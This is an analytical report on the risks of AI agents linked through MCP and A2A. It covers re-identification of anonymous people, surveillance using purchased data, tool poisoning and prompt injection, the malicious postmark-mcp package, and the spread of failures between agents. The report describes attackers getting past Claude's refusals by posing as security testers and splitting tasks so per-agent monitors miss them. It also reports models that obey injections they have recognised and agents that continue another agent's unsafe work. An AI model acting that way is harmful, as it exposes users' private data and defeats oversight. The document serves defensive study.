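In those tests every target had a match to find. Someone searching a whole population would mostly be looking at accounts that have none, and each of these is an opportunity to accuse a stranger. Let *m* be the share of accounts with a match. For these accounts, *R* is the share the attacker identifies correctly and *W* the share it identifies wrongly. *F* is the share of the other accounts for which it names somebody anyway. Lermen and colleagues give the relation, here in simplified notation:

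precision = *mR* ÷ (*mR* + *mW* + (1 − *m*)*F*)

Take an invented attack with *R* = 50%, *W* = 1% and *F* = 1%. If every account has a match, precision is 98%. If only one account in a hundred has a match, it is

0.005 ÷ (0.005 + 0.0001 + 0.0099) = 33%,

so two of every three people named are the wrong person.

An attacker can reduce false matches by naming people only when the model is very confident. Lermen and colleagues calculate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method could still find about 9% of the matchable users at 90% precision. They tested it on Reddit histories they had split in two, and those halves are more alike than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps apart. Even at 90% precision, one in ten of the people named would be the wrong person. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* warns that analysts tend to treat a system's output as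 correct and may fear blame for ignoring a flag more than for acting on a false one.

An agent may also identify someone without being asked. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents pairs of datasets, one anonymised and one with names, and an ordinary analysis task. Claude 4.5 linked the right individual in 16 of 20 cases. When the researchers explicitly asked for identities, GPT-5 succeeded in 19 of 20. They also gave a Gemini agent 40 anonymised search histories from a 2006 leak at the internet company AOL, excluding those in which users had searched for themselves. The researchers could corroborate the names it gave for ten of them. Naming a history ties that person to every search in it, including any about illness, debt or divorce.

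### How much access adds

Wen and Li come closest to separating the effect of access from the effect of the model's abilities. They generated 822 interviews from public information about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit, so they knew the correct answers. They ran 15 model configurations on the interviews, testing four models with and without web search.

The open-weight model Kimi K3 gave at least one confident name for 39.4% of the interviews with search and 12.3% without it. For GLM-5.3 Flash, another open-weight model, the rate fell from 35.2% to 5.6%. More than 93% of each model's confident names were still correct without search, so losing access mostly reduced how often the models gave confident names, rather than how accurate those names were. Some risk remained without search, because three open-weight models still identified between 15 and 28% of the people from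 what they had learned in training.

When a page naming the right person appeared in the search results, the models chose that name 91.2% of the time, but even the most successful configuration retrieved such a page for only 53.3% of the interviews. The models found it harder to find the evidence than to recognise it, so they would probably identify more people if they could also search records that are not on the open web.

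Masking details and instructing models to respect privacy helped only partly. Wen and Li used standard software to mask names and places in 143 transcripts that at least one configuration had identified. At least one configuration still identified 85.3% of them. An instruction to respect privacy reduced average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%, but in 37% of the cases where a model withheld a name, its searches had already found it. An organisation running an open-weight model on its own computers can also omit this instruction.

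### Records the government can buy

Records beyond the open web are often for sale. Phone apps collect their users' locations, and commercial data brokers buy them, combine them with credit files, public registers and browsing records, and sell the result. US government agencies are among the customers. Two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, describe these purchases in a court filing, *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026). They report that the Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a separate database of phone locations inside the United States, and that its staff need only internal approval to search it. They also report that US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, which lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it and follow any of them elsewhere.

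The police would need a warrant to force a company to hand over much of this. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to obtain seven days of a person's past locations from a phone company. Until then, courts had generally treated records that people leave with a bank or phone company as outside the Fourth Amendment. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), the Court extended the reasoning to shorter periods, because even a brief location history can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally. *Chatrie* concerned a "geofence", a demand for data on the phones near a certain place at a certain time, which is much the same search that Locate X sells.

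Just Security explains that agencies read both decisions as limits on compelling a company to disclose records. On that reading, agencies need no warrant to buy records, because the broker sells them willingly. This view has some merit, since an advertiser or a foreign government may be able to buy the same file, and it can seem odd to forbid only the Pentagon to look at it. But the government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people or put them on a watchlist. The people in the file also had little say in the sale. An advisory panel to the Director of National Intelligence observed in 2022 that the government could never have compelled billions of people to carry tracking devices, yet smartphones had the same effect.

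Buying data also spares agencies the work of getting a warrant for each search. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have barred agencies from buying certain data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The Senate did not take it up, and similar bills are pending. Intelligence agencies share a 2024 policy on commercial data, but it lets each agency decide which datasets are sensitive and which safeguards to apply.

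### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

These purchases became a public issue in early 2026 through a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The military was already running Anthropic's model Claude on its classified networks, under terms that prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted terms that allowed any lawful use, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gave purchased data as the example. He wrote that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that powerful AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone's life. In his view, such surveillance was legal only because the law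 had not caught up.

The Pentagon's chief technology officer answered that no further restriction was necessary because law and Pentagon policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. But Just Security reports that the Pentagon does not count its purchases of commercial data as mass domestic surveillance, so a ban on such surveillance does not cover the activity Amodei described. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other technology companies for "lawful operational use" of their AI.

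More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have argued that the data for mass surveillance already exists in separate systems, and that the missing part is an "AI layer" to join it. They made this argument in a brief supporting Anthropic, which they filed in a personal capacity within hours of Anthropic suing over its designation as a supply-chain risk (Nolan, 2026). The Pentagon had made that designation in March, using a label it had previously applied only to foreign companies.

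Of the four steps, this dispute is mostly about matching, interpretation and repetition, because an agency that has bought a location file already has access to it. A shared protocol could make it easier to connect that file to the agency's other databases, but neither Amodei's argument nor the Pentagon's reply depends on which protocol the agency uses.

The courts have so far divided on the label. In August, a federal trial judge, Rita Lin, struck it down as retaliation for criticism, and the government said it would appeal (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*). In a separate case, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one on 25 September that a 2018 procurement law allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its systems. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, and the court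 had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, since it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Both lawsuits are about excluding a supplier, so they are unlikely to settle whether the government may use AI to analyse data it has bought.

### Personal assistants that pool private data

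People also assemble such profiles of themselves. A personal assistant becomes more useful with each account its owner connects. By logging in to their mailbox, calendar, bank account and health records, the owner links them all to one person, so nobody has to infer whose they are.

Suppose a man asks his AI assistant whether he can afford to take Thursday off. The assistant finds a hospital appointment in his calendar, a low balance in his bank account, and an email in which his manager complains about his absences. It answers that he should ask for paid sick leave. Neither his bank nor his hospital had all three facts, but the conversation now contains them, along with the conclusion that he is sick, short of money and at risk of losing his job.

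MCP keeps the servers separate, but the host application has access to the data from all of them. If the host runs in a company's data centre, a thief may need to break into only that company to get the data, and a court may need to order only that company to hand it over. At home, a controlling partner with access to the phone can ask the agent one question instead of searching ten apps.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, which runs the encrypted messaging app Signal, gave a similar warning at the South by Southwest conference in March 2025. Whittaker described an agent that finds a concert, buys the tickets, enters the date in a calendar and messages friends about it. It would need access to the browser, a payment card, the calendar and the messaging app, and would probably send the data to a remote server for processing. Whittaker said this threatened the "blood-brain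 barrier" between apps and the operating system. Signal's encryption protects a message as it travels between two phones, but not from an agent that the recipient has allowed to read it.

Some companies already held much of this data in one place before agents existed. Google, for example, had a detailed record of anyone who used it for mail, calendar, maps and phone backups. The protocol extends this pooling to companies with different owners, including banks and hospitals. A model that runs entirely on the user's device would avoid sending the data to a remote server, but the data would still be in one place on the device.

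Many assistants also store notes about their users between conversations, so a fact from the health records may still be available months later when the user asks for help with a letter to a landlord. Ko and colleagues mention that sensitive content can resurface from such persistent memory. Mireshghallah and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a benchmark called CIMemories, which gave models more than a hundred stored facts about each of several invented users, then set tasks for which only some of the facts were appropriate. The worst rate of inappropriate disclosure was 69%. GPT-5's rate was 0.1% after one task, but its disclosures accumulated to 9.6% over 40 tasks. Instructions to protect privacy tended to make the models share everything or nothing.

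### Profiling before MCP

Government agencies combined records on a large scale long before MCP. Just Security describes how intelligence agencies used Gotham, a Palantir software product, to merge location, financial and social media data into accounts of a person's routines and contacts. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used another Palantir tool to link government and commercial databases. According to the ACLU and CDT, ICE has also profiled millions of residents from utility records, driver's licences and number plates. These agencies paid for their connectors and did not need a common standard to get them.

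Whether the protocol matters to a given watcher depends largely on how many people share the cost of the connectors. Suppose someone wants to combine 30 sources, and a custom connector costs 5,000 dollars while a connection through a shared protocol costs 100. An analyst needs three hours at 50 dollars to match and read one person's records, and a model does it for 2 dollars. The model's price is within the range that Lermen and colleagues paid, and the other figures are invented. The cost per person is then:

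| Connections and analysis | Cost per person, 100 people | Cost per person, 1 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Custom connectors, human analysts | $1,650 | $150.15 |
| Shared protocol, human analysts | $180 | $150.00 |
| Custom connectors, model | $1,502 | $2.15 |
| Shared protocol, model | $32 | $2.00 |

For an agency watching a million people, nearly all the savings come from the model, and the protocol saves 15 cents per person. For a landlords' association or a small-town police department watching a hundred people, the protocol saves more than the model, and together they reduce the cost by 98%. This suggests that the counterargument is right about the largest agencies but not about smaller organisations, for which connectors used to be too expensive. A large agency would also benefit from the protocol if it wanted thousands of sources. Connecting 3,000 sources would cost 15 dollars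 per person with custom connectors and 30 cents with the protocol.

The calculation assumes that custom connectors will remain expensive, but they may not. Coding assistants can write them, and they already help write most new MCP servers. If a model can read a website's documentation and produce a working connector in a few minutes for a dollar, the protocol saves very little, and cheap surveillance would have spread without it.

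None of the re-identification experiments settles this. Wen and Li compared results with and without a search tool, but the relevant comparison is between two ways of connecting the same model to the same sources. An experiment could give one model 30 databases of invented people in three forms: as MCP servers, as ordinary web interfaces with documentation, and as websites to read through a browser. The researchers would record how many people the model identified, the cost per identification, and the hours of human work needed for set-up. They would then repeat the search every week for several months while the databases changed their formats, because the protocol should also make repeated searches cheaper.

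Evidence from real use would be more convincing. When a data broker adds an MCP server, researchers could compare how many different people its customers look up before and after, using brokers without one as a control. If the table is roughly right, searches by small customers should increase much more than searches by large agencies. Brokers hold the records needed for this comparison but have little reason to publish them.

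## How a compromise spreads through connected tools

An agent that reads from many sources takes in text written by people its user doesn't know, some of whom may be trying to take control of the agent. The connections that make searching easy also let an attacker who succeeds use the agent's other tools. Malicious text from one source can therefore cause harm in a mailbox or payment service that is itself secure.

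### Routes into an agent

In prompt injection, an attacker plants text that the agent follows as an instruction. Suppose the assistant that looked for the plumber's invoice opens a stranger's email that asks AI assistants to forward the latest bank statement. A language model receives the user's request and the email as one stretch of text. It is trained to give more weight to the user, but nothing in the model reliably separates instructions from material to read.

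The text can also arrive before the agent has called any tool, because the model's input includes the servers' tool descriptions. In tool poisoning, a server's operator hides an instruction in one of these descriptions. The user sees the description only if the application displays it. The attack can work even if the model never calls the poisoned tool, because the instruction can direct the model to misuse a tool from another server. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built all the tests in *MCPTox* this way, partly because a call to a legitimate tool looks less suspicious.

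A server may also turn harmful after the user approves it. In 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a server that offered a harmless tool description at installation and replaced it after its second use. The new description led the agent to fetch a user's messages from a separate, trusted WhatsApp server. The US National Security Agency (NSA) guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) uses this case as an example and warns that a server the user already trusts can often gain new abilities or reach new data without a new approval request.

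Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. For example, an AI personnel assistant may have access to salary records and answer questions from staff. If an employee words a question so that the assistant looks up a colleague's salary, the records server accepts the assistant's credentials and releases the figure.

Delegation extends the same problem to other agents. A scheduling agent with no access to money may still be able to send a task through A2A to a finance agent that has a payment tool. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) warns that a compromised agent can use another agent's MCP tools in this way, bypassing the isolation between them. Because A2A agents are opaque to each other, the finance agent receives the task but not the email or web page that prompted it.

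The routes differ in how much they owe to the model and how much to the protocols:

| Route | Weakness it exploits | What the protocols make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Injected text in a tool's result | The model may follow text it was only supposed to read | Text from one server can trigger tools on all the others |
| Misleading tool description | The model takes the description as a fact about the tool | Any server can put free text into the model's input before a task starts |
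| Change after approval | People approve a server once; the model may make no mistake at all | A server can change its tools or code under the same name |
| Confused deputy | The model cannot reliably tell whose wishes it is carrying out | Credentials show which agent or user is calling, not who prompted the call |
| Delegation to a stronger agent | The receiving model accepts another agent's request as legitimate | Agents of different companies can exchange tasks without a custom link |

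### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

To steal data through prompt injection, an attacker needs an agent that has access to private data, reads text the attacker can plant, and can send data out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, although an injected instruction could still do other damage, such as deleting files. The agent's ability to send data out is easy to overlook, since even a web search can carry private data in its search terms.

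A single server can supply all three. According to the NSA, users of the GitHub MCP server gave it blanket access to act for them. It could then read their private code repositories, read public ones where strangers can post text, and write to the public ones. Researchers showed that an agent with this access could make private material public.

More often the three come from different servers. Suppose that 30% of servers give access to private data, 30% return text that outsiders can write and 30% can send data out, and that these properties are independent. The percentages are invented. One server then has all three with probability 0.3³ = 2.7%. An agent with *n* servers lacks any given property with probability 0.7ⁿ, so

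probability of all three = (1 − 0.7ⁿ)³,

which is 58% for five servers and 92% for ten.

When each connection needed custom code, a developer who linked a private mailbox to a public website had at least one chance to consider the combination. With a shared protocol, a user can add a mail server and, months later, a web reader. Each server may be safe by itself, but nobody has to check whether they are safe together.

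### The chance of meeting a harmful server

Every additional server is also another chance that one of them is harmful. If each independently has a 1% chance, an agent with 50 servers meets at least one with probability

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

With ten servers the probability is about 10%, and with a hundred it is 63%.

Servers aren't independent because they share authors, code libraries and hosting companies, so they tend to become harmful together. If the average chance that a server is harmful stays at 1%, this clustering makes an agent less likely to meet any harmful server, but when it does, it meets more of them. In the extreme case, all 50 servers contain the same component, which has a 1% chance of being malicious. The agent then has a 99% chance of meeting no harmful servers and a 1% chance of meeting 50. The average is still half a harmful server per agent, the same as with independent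 servers, but if the component is malicious, every agent that uses it fails on the same day.

Differences between users also lower the figure. If half of all users install only safe servers and the other half choose from a pool in which 2% are harmful, their chances of installing a harmful server are 0% and 64%, which average 32%. Spreading harmful servers more evenly than chance would raise the figure above 39%, but it could never exceed 50 × 1% = 50%.

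The formula counts only harmful servers, but an attacker can also use the tools on harmless ones, because a single poisoned description can make the agent misuse the other 49 servers.

### How often attacks succeed

Wang and colleagues wrote 1,348 test cases using 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. In each, they placed a poisoned tool description beside the server's genuine tools, gave the model an innocent request and recorded which tool it tried to call. Across 20 model configurations, the attack succeeded 36.5% of the time on average and 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini. No model explicitly refused in more than 3% of cases. More capable models were often easier to attack, which Wang and colleagues attribute to better instruction following.

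That study counted an attack as successful once the model produced the harmful call. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) also executed the calls in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*. In July 2026 they planted a secret in a folder and connected agents to one legitimate server and one malicious one. They combined 18 models, 45 attacks and 12 set-ups, 11 of which were frameworks (software libraries for building agents). Of the 9,215 runs that gave a clear result, 2,113 (22.9%) counted as successful attacks. The attacker's endpoint logged a request in 742 of these, and in 255 the request contained the secret. Both counts are lower than 2,113 partly because many of the attacks were designed to send data to a dummy tool that recorded the call and passed nothing on.

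The rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, with GPT-5.5 at 12.4%. The framework usually mattered much less than the model. Nine of the 12 set-ups had overall rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none of the frameworks checked tool descriptions for hidden instructions. Pydantic AI had a lower rate of 16.6% because it rejects two tools with the same name, which happened to block attacks that copied a legitimate tool's name.

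Newer models were not always safer. Attacks succeeded far less often against Anthropic's recent models than against its older ones, but twice as often against Mistral Large 3 as against Mistral Large 2. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but still carried out the instruction.

Confused-deputy attacks succeeded in 161 of 627 runs (26%), and attacks passed from one agent to another in 16 of 120 (13%). The second figure is less certain because Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that their tests under-represent delegation.

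Success rates from different benchmarks are hard to compare. Against DeepSeek-R1, more than 60% of the attacks in the 2025 study succeeded, compared with 3.6% of those in 2026. The attacks differed, and the version of the model may have too. The 2026 attacks also came from published techniques, so some models may have been trained on similar ones, and an attacker who invents a new technique may succeed more often. Even at a success rate of 0.4%, if it held in practice, an attacker who reached a million agents would succeed 4,000 times.

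### The altered Postmark server

The best-known real theft through an MCP server used a package called postmark-mcp and did not involve deceiving a model. A developer published the package on 15 September 2025 on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. It copied the code of the MCP server made by Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies' software. Postmark says it had no part in the package and had not yet published its server on npm.

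Two days later, version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. Koi, a security company, noticed the change and contacted the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package. It was gone from npm by 25 September, according to the timeline in Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails*. Copies that people had already installed continued to leak email after the deletion.

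Nobody knows how many messages the developer received. Koi guessed between 3,000 and 15,000 a day, assuming that the package had 1,500 downloads a week and that a fifth of them were in active use. The Hacker News (2025) put the total at 1,643 downloads, and automated systems often account for some downloads. Koi, which sells protection against such packages, presented the case as a warning about tools that work properly for months before turning malicious, but this package had been public for only two days when it did so.

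The agent chose the correct tool and filled in the correct recipient, and the server added the hidden address afterwards. Even if the application had shown the user every input before sending, as the MCP specification advises, the user would have seen an ordinary email. Malicious code in a conventional email library could have done the same, but MCP made it normal to install a stranger's server and let an agent send email through it unattended.

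### What the NSA recommends

In guidance released on 20 May 2026, the NSA concludes that MCP's security is "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees", and that adoption has outpaced the protocol's security model. It also criticises the protocol's optional authorization and weak rules for access tokens. The guidance cites the November 2025 specification, so its warnings about stolen sessions predate the July redesign, which removed sessions from the protocol.

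Several recommendations are meant to break up the dangerous combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Organisations should keep tools that handle public data apart from those that handle health, financial or classified records, and preferably run servers for private data on their own machines. Outgoing traffic should have to pass through a filtering proxy, a program that allows connections only to approved addresses. Each tool should run in a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach.

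The NSA advises treating the output of every tool, even a vetted one, as untrusted input to the next step. It suggests adding digital signatures and expiry times to messages so that recipients can reject any that have been altered or are sent again after they expire. It also recommends that organisations keep an inventory of their MCP servers and scan their networks for unauthorised ones.

These measures would have given uneven protection against the Postmark copy. A company could have used an inventory to find out whether it was exposed. A proxy that checked only destinations would have allowed the traffic, because the stolen copies left through Postmark's own service, which the company had presumably approved.

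### What the official registry checks

One response to these risks is to vet servers before people install them. The MCP project opened an official registry in September 2025, a week before the Postmark copy appeared, and still labels it a preview. Each entry gives a server's name, a description, and either the location of its package or its remote address, but the registry doesn't store the server's code.

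The registry verifies that a publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain at the start of its server's name. For example, only the owner of example.com can publish under `com.example`. This makes it harder to impersonate a company, if people look at the full name, but it does not prevent anyone from publishing malicious code under their own account.

The maintainers of the official MCP Registry leave code scanning to package registries such as npm and to the marketplaces that copy the official list. *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". Maintainers remove malware and spam when they learn of it, but they do not remove servers solely for having security vulnerabilities. A removed entry normally remains readable with the status "deleted", and each marketplace decides whether to drop it.

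This division of work was deliberate. In May 2025 Tadas Antanavicius, one of the maintainers, said the project would defer source-code scanning and countermeasures against tool poisoning until after the first version (Gooding, 2025, *MCP Community Begins Work on Official MCP Metaregistry*). The Model Context Protocol group that runs the registry now lists identity checks, moderation tools and flagging by users among its responsibilities, but not code scanning. The registry's moderation policy describes it as a community project with limited capacity. Package registries are also a natural place to scan the code because they hold it.

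The drawback is that each party can expect another to do the checking. Shaikh and Montaruli sent four organisations a total of five reports about weaknesses in how tools are handled, and the organisations rejected all five. The makers of the LangChain framework said their library should pass on exactly what a server provides. The maintainers of MCP's software kit pointed to the host application's review of tool calls. The company deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expects users to vet an MCP server as they would any other outside service. That is a reasonable demand on a company with a security team, but few individuals can audit a server's code.

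### How well scanning and signing work

The registry listed 21,643 servers in August 2026. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, was able to retrieve source code for 14,353 of them and searched it for 31 suspicious patterns. The scanner reported a serious weakness in 11.1% of the scanned servers. Kraishan then checked a sample of 294 findings of all kinds by hand and judged 56% of them genuine. Correcting for false alarms lowers the share of servers with a serious weakness to about 7.6%. The most common serious weakness was accepting network connections without checking who was calling. A server's popularity on GitHub barely predicted its safety.

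Kraishan's scan found no tool poisoning. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Hasan and colleagues that reported it in 5.5% of 1,899 servers. The two studies used different collections of servers and different detectors, and Kraishan suspects that differences between detectors explain part of the variation among such studies. The patterns Kraishan searched for would also miss disguised instructions. This result is good evidence that crude poisoning is rare in the official registry, but weaker evidence about skilled attackers.

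Testing live servers reveals problems that searching source code can miss. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 servers on the public internet in July 2026 and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. About 92% of the servers did not use OAuth, a common standard for granting access, though a server that offers only public data may not need it. Between two consecutive rounds of measurement, 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared within three days, so any list of vetted servers would soon be out of date.

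Shaikh and Montaruli measured how well a simple scanner detects poisoned descriptions. It caught 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Most of the false alarms came from descriptions that mentioned another tool for a good reason. At those rates, a marketplace that scanned 10,000 descriptions, ten of them poisoned, would catch about four of the ten and get around 720 false alarms. The scanner would also have missed the Postmark copy, whose malicious line was in the code and not in a description.

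A digital signature shows who published a file and that nobody has altered it since. It would not have exposed the Postmark copy, because the developer who added the malicious line was also the publisher and could have signed it. Signatures do help when someone tampers with another person's package. For one package format, the registry requires a hash, a short fingerprint of the file. Applications check the downloaded file against this hash before installing it, but the registry does not check whether they match.

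Kraishan also recommends pinning, as do Shaikh and Montaruli. With pinning, an application records a fingerprint of what the user approved and raises an alert if that later changes. This would address a real gap, since Kraishan found that 40.6% of the 8,900 servers with more than one version had changed silently, for example by rewriting their description while keeping the same identifiers. By another measure, 370 of the same servers had moved their remote address to a different host. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor an application can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Publishers cannot edit the registry entry for an existing version, but they can point a new version to a different host. Entries also omit the tool definitions, so changes to the tools do not appear in the registry.

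Frequent changes also make pinning tiresome. At least half of the servers that changed did so for the first time within a day of publication. A user who gets an alert for every revised description will soon approve the revisions without reading them. Pinning a package to a fixed version would have protected anyone who installed the Postmark copy before version 1.0.16, but it also delays security fixes. For a remote server, the application can record only the address and the tool descriptions, and the operator can change the server's code without altering either.

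## What happens when many agents can act together

An attacker who takes over one agent gains that agent's tools. Agents also exchange messages, read the same files and run on the same few models, so a problem in one can soon spread to many others. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report on multi-agent risks, Hammond and colleagues warned that groups of agents could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". Anderson discusses three ways agents can fail together in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the same foundation. In miscoordination, agents get in each other's way although their goals are compatible. In conflict, their goals clash and they work against each other. In collusion, they cooperate when they should act independently.

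For deciding what to do about it, it helps to ask where the trouble starts. The table uses hotel bookings as an example.

| Risk | Example | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| One operator misuses many agents | A thief directs a hundred agents to break into hotels' customer records | Closing the thief's accounts |
| A problem passes from agent to agent | One assistant misreads a cancellation rule and others copy the mistake | Fewer contacts, or checks on what agents accept from each other |
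| Many agents fail alike | A thousand assistants on one model all request the same cheap room at once | A wider variety of models |
| Agents coordinate unprompted | Hotels' pricing agents settle on the same high price, which no hotel asked for | Testing agents in groups |

In the last three rows, every agent may have passed its own safety tests. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that a group of individually safe agents can still be unsafe.

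### One operator running many agents

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that someone was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

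Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. They mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps: moving from reconnaissance to attack, using stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and deciding which data to take. In one example, agents spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. At that ratio, one person could keep about 20 such jobs running.

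The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small jobs that each looked legitimate, so an agent that saw only one job had little reason to refuse. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that a monitor that watches each agent separately also misses attacks split in this way.

The agents' mistakes slowed the group down. Claude reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic estimated the 80 to 90% figure from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and could see only what passed through its own model.

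The group wrote little malware and relied mostly on open-source programs such as network scanners and password crackers. MCP servers let Claude run these programs on remote machines, operate a browser and analyse code. According to Anthropic, the group's development work went mainly into integrating these tools. MCP presumably made that work cheaper, but a state-sponsored group could have paid for custom connectors, so the campaign would probably have been possible without it.

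Smaller attackers have more to gain from ready-made connections. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that every class of attacker the company investigated between December 2025 and August 2026, including lone individuals, worked in the same way. Anyone can now download frameworks that supply much of the set-up. In one case, criminals who had breached a software provider collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they show what small groups can do with agents but not how often they do it.

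### When a problem passes from agent to agent

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease with a reproduction number, *R*, the average number of people each infected person infects. The same calculation works for a planted instruction or a copied mistake:

*R* = contacts per agent × chance that each contact passes the problem on.

With a 10% chance per contact,

8 × 10% = 0.8 and 16 × 10% = 1.6.

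When *R* is 0.8, ten affected agents pass the problem to eight others, those eight pass it to about six, and it eventually dies out. One affected agent leads on average to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 cases, including itself. When *R* is 1.6, the number of new cases grows by 60% each round, so starting from one agent, there are about 110 new cases in the tenth round.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI trading systems, uses this model and states its main assumptions, which are that transmissions are independent and that the network branches like a tree, so two affected agents never contact the same third one. These assumptions suit the beginning of an outbreak, before many contacts reach agents that already have the problem. The simple formula also assumes that all agents are equally connected and equally susceptible, and that nobody repairs them. Even when *R* is above 1, an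 outbreak can end by chance. With 16 contacts per agent and a 10% chance of transmission per contact, about a third of outbreaks that start with a single agent die out.

A shared protocol mainly affects the number of contacts. If developers halve the chance of transmission but easier connections triple the number of contacts, *R* rises by half. The effect is largest on a forum where every agent reads every post, because each agent is then in contact with all the others. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* calculates that on such a forum, *R* passes the threshold for even the most resistant model it covers once there are more than ten agents.

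Cleaning up affected agents slows an attack's spread. *AgentWorm* (2026) models a network in which each agent has five contacts per round and owners clean up 5% of the affected agents per round. At the success rates measured in the paper's tests, the attack spreads 21 to 32 times as fast as owners remove it. The paper's formulas imply that owners would have to clean up between two thirds and four fifths of the affected agents every round to stop it. This is a projection for an idealised network, and nobody has observed an outbreak of this kind.

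#### Experiments on spread

Agents can affect each other without a direct connection. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated personal assistants that never exchanged messages. Their owners asked them to read and write ordinary documents, then passed the documents to other people who had their own assistants. In the larger simulations, an instruction planted in one document reached 60 to 80% of the assistants through chains of up to eight steps.

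The researchers tuned the instruction for each model beforehand. The main version also worked only if assistants could contact an outside service, so strict limits on outgoing connections would have blocked it.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines a single handover between agents. The researchers built 20 scenarios in which an agent could take a prohibited action and tested four model configurations on them. The agents took the action in 0 to 5% of scenarios on normal tasks, but in 40 to 95% when they were given another agent's half-finished unsafe work and told to continue. They were also 5 to 45 percentage points more likely to cause harm this way than when someone asked for the same harm directly.

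An agent that almost never starts harmful behaviour may still continue it once it is under way. If agents start such behaviour once in 100,000 runs, a company with a million runs will see about ten starts, and the outcome then depends on how the other agents respond. Wu and colleagues used a modified model to write the unsafe work because natural examples are hard to collect. They state that they did not demonstrate a self-sustaining outbreak.

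Groups of agents can also make a mistake that nobody deliberately introduced. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), four agents had to choose between two options, for example in hiring or buying a property. The facts they all shared pointed to the worse option, and the facts that would have corrected this were known only to individual agents. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85% of cases, compared with only 17 to 36% for groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. When groups chose wrongly, agents had either not mentioned the decisive facts or given way to the apparent consensus.

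A 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, cited by Anderson, found that the spread of harmful ideas between agents is currently easy to mitigate. Anderson adds that this result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would spread among real agents.

### Agents that fail alike

Agents can fail together without communicating. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents running on the same model began building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". That did little damage, but this tendency to act alike caused a serious failure when agents had to share a computer system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They flooded it with as many as 30 requests per second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of their 2.4 million job requests.

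Similar agents are also poor at checking each other. Suppose an agent that processes invoices misses 10% of the faulty ones, and a second agent with the same error rate reviews its work. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of the faulty invoices get past both. If they run on the same model and overlook the same faults, 10% get past both and the review achieves nothing. Anderson therefore recommends that agents and the systems that monitor them run on different models, ideally from different families.

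A common protocol does not make models more alike, though it adds shared servers and software kits that can also fail everywhere at once.

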